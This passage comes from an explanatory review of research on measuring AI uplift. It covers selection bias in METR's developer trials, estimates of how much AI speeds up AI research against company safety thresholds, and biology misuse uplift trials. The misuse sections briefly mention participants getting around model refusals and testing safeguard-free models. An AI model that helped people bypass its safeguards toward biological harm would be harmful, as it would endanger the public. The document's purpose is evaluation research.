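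Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. With AI, 70 of them take 0.95 of the usual time and the other 30 take 0.25. Averaging the logarithms gives

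0.7 × log 0.95 + 0.3 × log 0.25 = −0.45

and e^−0.45 is 0.64, so AI cuts the typical time by about 36%. The developer dreads doing the 30 by hand, and the trial's result depends on how many of them she submits:

| Tasks she submits | Time saved, according to the trial |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 36% |
| The 70 and half of the 30 | 25% |
| Only the 70 | 5% |

Each result is correct for the tasks she submitted, because the random draw divides those tasks fairly. A larger trial would not help. With a thousand tasks like the 70, and as much scatter as in METR's first trial, the interval would run from about 12% less time to 2% more, far from the 36% saving. The error is even larger for an employer who counts total hours. If the 70 tasks take an hour each by hand and the 30 take five hours each, AI cuts the total from 220 hours to 104, a saving of 53%, but a trial of the 70 still gives 5%.

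METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps. This assumes that developers withheld the tasks on which AI saves the most time. They could only guess which tasks those were, and developers in the first trial expected AI to save time when it cost them time. If such expectations were unrelated to actual savings, leaving out the withheld tasks would not bias the estimate. But the developers in the first trial did have some sense of which tasks suited AI, so METR is probably right about the direction of the error. METR also thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the size of the error, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

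Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks because it happens after random assignment and makes the two groups of tasks differ. Suppose AI halves the time for every task, and each group has eight tasks that take one hour by hand and two that take ten. If developers abandon the two long tasks in the no-AI group, the remaining no-AI tasks average one hour. The AI group keeps its long tasks and has a geometric mean of 0.79 hours, so AI seems to save 21% instead of 50%. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects this if they foresaw which tasks would be long, but not if they gave up on tasks that turned out harder than expected. Researchers can reduce the bias by recording the hours developers spent before giving up and treating them as the minimum time the task would have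 taken.

### An outside reanalysis

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied. Across all developers, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is some evidence that developers withheld tasks on which AI saves more time, which would bias the result downwards. The evidence is weak because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that made the difference large. The one-hour threshold also separates long tasks from short ones, since AI cannot save an hour on a task that takes 50 minutes by hand.

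TFD also fitted a model in which AI's effect varies by developer. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. Some developers may have gained more than their estimates suggest, because this kind of model pulls individual estimates towards the average to allow for the luck in extreme results.

Finally, TFD made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the trial. This raised the overall saving to 20%. Half is probably too high, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. But the assumed savings may be too low. One developer expected AI to cut some tasks from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%, far more than the 12% in TFD's most favourable group. TFD warns that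 the calculation cannot correct for selection. In the invented example, a researcher who had only the 70 tasks could not tell from the data that the other 30 existed.

### Timing work while agents run

Even when developers were willing to take part, METR could not always tell how long a task had taken, because some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes describing it, the agent works for 50 minutes, and she spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task took 75 minutes from start to finish, 25% more than by hand, but only 25 minutes of her own work, 58% less. The better figure is 25 minutes if she did 50 minutes of useful work on something else while the agent ran, 75 if she waited, and somewhere in between if she worked but kept losing her place.

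In its analysis of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once however many agents were running, so parallel sessions did not count the same time twice. But this method misses time people spend reading an agent's work without typing, and counts a single short message as ten minutes.

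The staff member who saved the most time ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR took this as a sign that its 2025 trial, in which developers did one task at a time, may have understated what AI could do. One unusual person among seven is weak evidence that running agents in parallel caused the savings, and METR notes that the extra tasks may have been less valuable. But a trial that forbids parallel work cannot measure its benefit, so METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger ones.

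One agent is enough to cause the timing problem if the developer does something else while it runs. The problem could therefore also affect the 84% of Claude Code users who, according to Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, run at most two agents at a time. Researchers could avoid it by randomly allowing or barring AI for whole weeks and comparing everything each developer finishes in those weeks. They would then need a sound measure of output, which timing individual tasks was supposed to make unnecessary.

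### Students and simulated batch processing

Long before AI, researchers had to make do with the participants and conditions they could get. Most of the people in Prechelt's collection of experiments were computer science students, who are easier to recruit than professionals. A new method may look better with students than it would at a company because they have few working habits to unlearn, or worse because they have less skill to apply to it. An experiment with only students cannot show which effect is larger.

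A control condition can also go out of date. Sackman and colleagues had to simulate batch processing in 1966 because their company already used time-sharing. They also let programmers choose their own language, which distorted the comparison. METR similarly let developers choose which tasks to submit.

Trials that bar AI are now in a similar position. A developer who has relied on agents for a year may be out of practice at writing code by hand and take longer than she once did. AI then looks more useful than it would if she had stayed in practice, whereas withheld tasks make it look less useful. Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to keep paying for the tool needs to know how the present staff would manage without it, but estimating how much AI has added since 2022 requires knowing how fast people worked when they were in practice.

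### Designs that keep a group without AI

METR lists several alternatives to its design, and other researchers have tried some of them. Each solves part of the problem:

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and short, intensive trials | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Money, and developers can postpone work that suits AI |
| Set tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | The tasks may not resemble real work |
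| Each developer always or never uses AI | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and many more participants |
| Random date or amount of access | Nobody gives up a tool they have | Leaves out keen early users, or measures only the effect of extra use |
| New model against old | Nobody works without AI | Does not measure the total effect of AI |
| Payment for giving up access | Shows how much each person values AI | The most money |

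Raising the pay is the simplest remedy. If the tasks in METR's second trial took two hours on average, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would have added about $160,000 to the cost. The pay needed will also rise as the tools improve, because developers will lose more time on each task they do without AI. A shorter trial might also help, since someone who would not give up AI for months might do so for two days. But developers who choose their own tasks can put off those that suit AI until the trial ends.

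Developers probably accept an hour or so without AI more readily when researchers set the task than when the work is their own. For Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), researchers could still find 52 developers for a randomized trial in which some learned a new Python library without AI. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and, Anthropic reports, scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier.

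According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), studies in which developers bring their own work are more realistic but smaller. The paper cites one with 19 participants, in which AI resolved only about half of the participants' real tasks.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered design that also avoids the timing problem. Participants attempt set tasks on a single day with different levels of AI, and the researchers compare the share of points each person earns under a marking scheme. The score depends on the work, not a time log, so it doesn't matter how participants divide their attention between agents. The same AI models also attempt every task alone, which shows how much the people add. Some tasks give the requirements as an interview transcript, which is closer to how developers learn what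 customers want, and the researchers will test whether AI helps less on those tasks.

Developers would have little reason to withhold particular tasks if each were randomly assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing. But METR expects this design to increase refusals, because half of the participants would lose AI altogether. It also needs far more people. The company trials in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* included thousands of developers and still produced an imprecise estimate. Those trials gave some developers autocomplete earlier than others, and did not take it away from anyone who depended on it.

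The last way to keep a group without AI is to pay developers to give it up. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that many developers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise. Researchers could ask each developer for the least they would accept to work without AI for a month, then draw a price at random for each. Anyone who asked for less than the price drawn would receive that price and give up AI, and everyone else would keep it. Developers would have no reason to exaggerate, because their answers would not affect the price. Among people who asked for the same amount, chance would decide who gave up AI, so researchers could estimate AI's effect at each amount and see whether those who value AI most also gain most from it.

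Paying developers to work without AI would be expensive. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent would have given up 29% of salary to keep AI for a month, which is $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month. Paying fifty developers that amount would cost $145,000, and half of respondents valued AI at more than 29% of salary.

### Designs that let everyone keep AI

Researchers can also randomize who gets a tool first, as long as some people don't have it yet. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code. The recruitment notice from MIT offered half of the participants access for two months and paid the others to take part. After six months, those given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group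 but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a research paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers.

Nobody in this trial had to give up an agent, but 25% of the control group used AI for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those given access to Claude Code. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering Claude Code to people who could already use other AI. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed also rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026, so there are fewer people left to recruit for a second trial. The design also leaves out the most enthusiastic users. Anthropic followed about 250 existing users separately and found that they produced more research than non-users, but they may have done so before they had agents.

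A company could randomize the order in which its teams get a new tool. This would avoid the assumption Chen and Stratton had to make, that firms that adopted AI earlier would otherwise have developed like the rest. Companies whose staff all have agents could instead randomize the spending limit, giving some teams twice the usual budget. This would show whether the extra AI use is worth the money, but not how teams with AI compare with teams without it.

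Another option is to compare a new model with an old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Counting only active time also excludes the time participants spend waiting for AI agents.

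The pilot used a single task, so its result could be quite different on another. This kind of ratio can also be large when the final results are close. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours and progress then slows, a slightly better model will reach the old model's final level much earlier.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared models without recruiting developers. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3). All 297 had used Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the ban, so they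 probably included the kind of enthusiast that METR's trial lost.

But the share of pull requests merged within a week could hardly rise, because these developers already merged 93% of theirs that quickly before Fable 5 came out. In a sample from the study, 95% of pull requests were merged by their own authors. After access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, so Hua was partly comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. The number of pull requests had more room to grow. In a separate comparison of developers who did and did not switch to other new models, those who switched merged 2.4% more per week, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That is evidence against a large jump in the first week after an upgrade. It does not contradict METR's pilot, which measured progress on one difficult task rather than the number of changes people submitted.

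Speedups measured between successive models can be multiplied to estimate the total speedup. If each of four new models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, people using the last model are about 2.9 times as fast as they were at the start. The errors also accumulate, so a standard error of 0.1 in the logarithm of each step gives a 95% interval for the total of about 1.9 to 4.2. The calculation assumes that the tasks stay the same while the models change, and the first step still has to be a comparison with people who worked without AI.

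## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI research is unusual because AI is both the tool and the product. A coding agent that speeds up the people who build AI helps them produce a better agent, which may speed them up further. AI companies call this loop recursive self-improvement.

### Why companies treat it as a risk

Some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Protections against dangerous new abilities might then not be ready in time. Suppose a safety team starts work at the first warning signs of such an ability and needs nine months to develop tests and defences. If models acquire the ability after a year, the team finishes three months early. If progress is twice as fast, models acquire it after six months and the team finishes three months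 late, unless AI has sped up the team's work too.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But it does not assume that safety work will keep pace, and admits it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement.

### The thresholds in three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous levels of AI capability and the precautions the company plans to take at each. The table gives the levels for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

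| Company | Threshold for speed | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist; at a lower level, help worth a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher |
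| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. In 2025 it had one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up progress. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and asked whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities.

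The current version, in force since July 2026, gives an example. If computing power for training triples each year and better algorithms add another threefold gain, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the overall rate is therefore a much harder test than doubling researchers' output.

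A company can measure the rate of progress by running all its models on the same benchmarks and fitting a trend. This takes several releases, and the result depends on how the company combines the benchmarks into one score. It is harder to tell how much of any speedup AI caused, because staff numbers and computing power usually grow at the same time. To find out, the company could give randomly chosen research teams a much larger budget for agents, keep computing power for experiments equal across all teams, and count the improvements that survive independent testing.

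A trial with three groups could test OpenAI's lower threshold. Some researchers would work with 2024 tools, some with those tools and a human engineer, and some with current AI. The threshold is met if the AI group does at least as well as the group with engineers. But few researchers are still in practice with 2024 tools, so the trial would have the same problem as other trials that bar AI. OpenAI's speed threshold is easier to observe, but confirmation comes late. If research moved at five times the 2024 speed, it would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate during a three-month confirmation period.

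The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not given a criterion for a superhuman research scientist, and that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but the reason was a model's hacking ability.

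Google DeepMind's speed threshold has no number, so a 30% or a 300% increase might count as substantial. Its automation threshold is easier to test, because researchers could give agents and human teams the same projects and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic at first relied heavily on staff surveys. METR notes that the surveys in the system cards (the safety documents published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that the later one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people.

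For Opus 4.5, the median answer was that AI made people 2x as productive, and the mean was above 3x. A few large answers can cause this kind of gap in a small group. If 17 people say 2x and one says 20x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3x. Most respondents were heavy Claude users, so even the median may not represent the whole staff. The typical answer in the Mythos poll was 4x.

The survey for Opus 4.6 also asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and none of the 16 respondents thought so. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking otherwise. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility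 that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could replace researchers.

Anthropic also published a study of 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20%. The study also found that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code. This is weak support for the self-reported gain, because other changes over the same period could explain some of the increase and pull requests have no fixed size. Respondents also said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. If that share applies to the 60%, about 16% of all their work would not otherwise have been done, and such tasks are often worth less than the time they would have taken by hand.

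By August 2026 Anthropic was estimating the overall pace of its progress. Its public risk report described a significant speedup from AI that was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to twofold.

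### Epoch AI's analysis of the Codex repository

Outsiders cannot see most of the code that AI companies write, but OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in public. Epoch AI, a research group, used the public code to estimate how much work Codex's engineers do in a day. It analysed 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and focused on 41 contributors with permission to change the code directly.

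Nobody knows how long these pull requests would have taken without AI, so Epoch AI had three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimate it. Each model read a description of the change and a sample of the code, then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to reproduce the change by hand. Epoch AI divided the median estimate evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work for that pull request, then added up each person's hours for each day.

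| Quarter | Days with a contribution | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The long days in the last column could reflect AI uplift, since nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day by hand, but they could also result from how the method dates work. If an engineer works nine hours on each of three days and saves the code only on the third, the method records one day with 27 hours of work. The rise in the share of long days since late 2025 is better evidence of uplift than the share itself, unless engineers also changed how often they save their work. The first quarter is a poor starting point because it covers only 101 days. The share fell after that quarter before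 it rose.

The judges' estimates may also be wrong. The judges mostly agreed on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the truth, the days in the last column contain at least 12 hours of work, which a dedicated engineer could do without AI. If the error is constant, the trend would still be upward. But AI may make code longer, and the judges might then count the extra code as extra work.

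Epoch AI warns that its results are not causal evidence and give only an upper bound on the time saved. Its intervals also treat every day as independent, although all the data came from the same 41 people. A few very productive engineers could account for much of the change. Codex was also a new project in 2025, which probably suited AI better than the old projects in METR's first trial.

### From coding speed to the pace of research

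None of these figures is an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. To derive one from them, a researcher has to show that faster coding makes people's work more valuable, that more valuable work leads to more finished experiments, and that more experiments lead to faster progress.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

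If researchers once spent half their time coding, Brooks's formula implies that even instant coding would only double their research. Their code would also only double if each piece of research needs a fixed amount of it. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that researchers found uses for much more code per project or that the average line is now worth less. If research output grows with the square root of code, as it would if coding and other work could partly replace each other, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If agents also write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles.

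A reader of Kwa's note described a less favourable experience in product development, where their team tested ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often. Extra code used to test more bad ideas still adds something, but less than the first tests did.

Surveys also provide evidence on the value of people's work. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a November survey in which the median of 101 respondents at OpenAI would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person is worth about 1.7 times as much. METR's survey of technical workers found a similar median value uplift of 1.4x to 2x. But the trade was hypothetical, and a team that lost four colleagues might miss them more than it expected.

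Experiments are easier to count. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. Its computing power also grew greatly over that period. If experiments per person and computing power per person both rose by half, AI might have contributed nothing. The published trend cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of more computing power, and it does not show how many experiments gave a clear answer or improved a model.

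OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as more than three days of research output. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, which is an input, like tokens, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full day.

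Agents' success rate is more informative. The Rundown AI reports that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated over that period, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. Performance was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the same agents failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, so people still chose most of the research directions.

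Experiments need computing power as well as people. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, other work took up about 85% of the freed computing power within a week. That suggests researchers had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on. If so, faster coding would mostly lengthen the queue. But agents can also help people choose better experiments or run each one with less computing power, which would ease the shortage.

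The size of this limit matters a lot for Anthropic's threshold. Suppose that half of overall progress comes from more computing power for training, which AI does not affect, and half from better algorithms, as in Anthropic's example. Suppose also that when researchers become A times as productive, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of A^w, where w is the weight of human work compared with computing power for experiments. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of (1 + A^w)/2.

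| Researchers' productivity | Overall progress if w = 0.5 | Overall progress if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.15 times | 1.09 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 9 times | 2 times | 1.47 times |
| 39 times | 3.6 times | 2 times |

Nobody knows the right value of w, and human work may become less important as computing power gets scarcer. But on these assumptions, even the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would leave the company below its threshold. A measured doubling would mean researchers had become at least nine times as productive.

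### An outside estimate of the pace

METR directly measured the last link in the chain, how fast the models improve. Its staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines many benchmarks and compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

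METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. For that, under the formula above with w = 0.5, researchers would have to be about six times as productive, more than Anthropic's staff typically reported. The formula may be wrong, staff may underestimate their gains, or benchmark scores may have risen faster than the underlying capabilities.

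The 80% figure is a judgement, because METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. It reviewed staff numbers, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen people. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can test. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the analysis in the way that Berger and colleagues did with the data on programming languages.

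### Whether the gains are understated or overstated

People who think the gains are understated point out that the randomized trials mostly tested older tools on ordinary software, while staff at AI companies have the newest models and unusual skill in using them. Very large gains for a small group could also matter more than the average gain, since a few results account for much of the progress in AI. The baseline may hide some of the effect too, because METR compared recent progress with a period in which researchers already had some help from AI, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to progress without significant help.

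Others think the gains are overstated. Staff surveys are the weakest evidence, given how badly the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. Some also argue that if ordinary engineering held back AI research, rich companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove the limit. This argument has some weight but isn't decisive, because recruiting and coordinating thousands of people is slow, while agents are available immediately. The benchmark trend is also in some doubt. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

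The sceptics have the better case on surveys and counts of code, but the evidence on the direction of change favours those who see large gains. The benchmark trend, the success rates and the volume of delegated work all rose in the same year, which makes an acceleration well above zero hard to dismiss. Whether AI speeds up research by a factor of exactly two is much less certain than either side's conclusion requires.

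### The unequal costs of error

Trials usually use a 5% significance level and 80% power, which limits false alarms more strictly than missed effects. This suits a company that might waste money on a useless tool. The priority should be reversed when the concern is a dangerous acceleration, because a missed effect could leave a company without the protections it needs, while a false alarm would waste time and computing power.

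When a company should act depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as imposing a needless restriction, a company should act once it believes there is more than a one in eleven chance that it has crossed the threshold. If METR's interval roughly describes the uncertainty, the chance that Anthropic's pace had at least doubled is more than one in three. A company would act on this evidence if its rule were to act unless the data ruled out a doubling, but not if it waited for proof. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar position. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

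False alarms also do harm. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Restrictions can also slow safety research, which uses the same models. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. If a company raises the alarm too often, its own staff may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

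These costs depend on what happens when a company crosses the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed at that point to pursuing goals from its safety roadmap, such as ambitious security projects and complete logs of its AI development. Doing this a year too early would waste some money but leave the company better protected, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Halting development costs far more and calls for stronger evidence. A company can only have that evidence in time if it starts the randomized comparisons between its research teams before it reaches the threshold.

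## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

Faster AI research is one kind of uplift that matters for risk. AI could also help people who want to cause harm but lack the skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the same help can be welcome or dangerous depending on who gets it.

Researchers can time programmers on their real jobs, but they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. In a misuse uplift trial, they instead give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar knowledge or skill, let some of them use AI, and have experts score the results. The best-known trials concern biology, partly because an infectious agent could spread far beyond its first victims.

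### How a misuse trial works

Researchers first decide which attackers they are worried about and what stops those people today. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the measure of success on an explicit description of the risk. Scoring written plans makes sense if beginners fail because they cannot plan, but a good plan is weak evidence of danger if they fail at the laboratory bench.

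The control group can usually search the internet, because much dangerous information is already public and researchers want to know what AI adds to it. The other group has the internet and an AI model, often without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. This lets researchers measure what an attacker could get from the model by getting around those safeguards. Experts then score both groups' work, ideally without knowing which group produced it.

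### Two early studies and a dispute over significance

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study at RAND, a US policy research organisation, using AI models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. In each of four invented scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. Eight specialists in biology or security scored each plan from 1 to 9.

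Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it averaged 3.52. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time if AI made no difference. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 1.2 points lower with AI to 0.8 points higher, so the study could have missed a moderate gain. The low scores are better evidence than the small gap, because no team, with or without AI, produced a plan good enough to work.

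Three extra teams showed how much the result depended on who took part. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25, even with AI to help them. A team skilled at getting around safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, but its members apparently did well because they read the scientific literature carefully. Only four specialists scored that team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the teams' scores differed by far more than the 0.22 points between conditions. Sackman and colleagues had the same problem in the 1960s when they compared groups of six programmers.

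OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Researchers randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of an imagined attack. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working method. OpenAI checked participants' criminal records, and it kept the trial small partly to limit how many people learned about such subjects. Unlike a larger trial of programmers, which only costs more money, a larger misuse trial also spreads dangerous knowledge.

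On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 higher than students without it. OpenAI called this a mild uplift at most, because none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which Berger and colleagues also used in their work on programming languages. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If the correction covered all 50 comparisons, it lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. If GPT-4 raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation, a one-sided test with 25 people in each condition would detect this about half the time at the 5% level, but less than one time in ten at the 0.1% level. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

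Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever succeeds. He said OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He was right about that, and OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main measure in advance.

Two of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each task were a separate coin flip. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to do better on all five. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. If five people out of 50 succeed,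 chance alone puts at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. Marcus had also picked this task from several, and the correction is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

The trial also does not show that AI helps experts more than students, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Some students spent time trying to get around the safeguards in their version.

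Another weakness of the scores was that people with GPT-4 wrote longer, more detailed answers. OpenAI suggested that people using only the internet may not have written down everything they found. If so, GPT-4 raised the completeness score partly by making answers longer, just as AI raises counts of lines of code by making programs wordier. The accuracy score, by contrast, could understate GPT-4's help. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised it for giving no credit for later steps when someone missed an early one. A person who got nearly everything else right could score about the same as one who had found nothing.

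### From written plans to laboratory work

In a trial reported alongside Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. All participants still made critical errors.

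Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is roughly 3.5 times as high and still a large gain.

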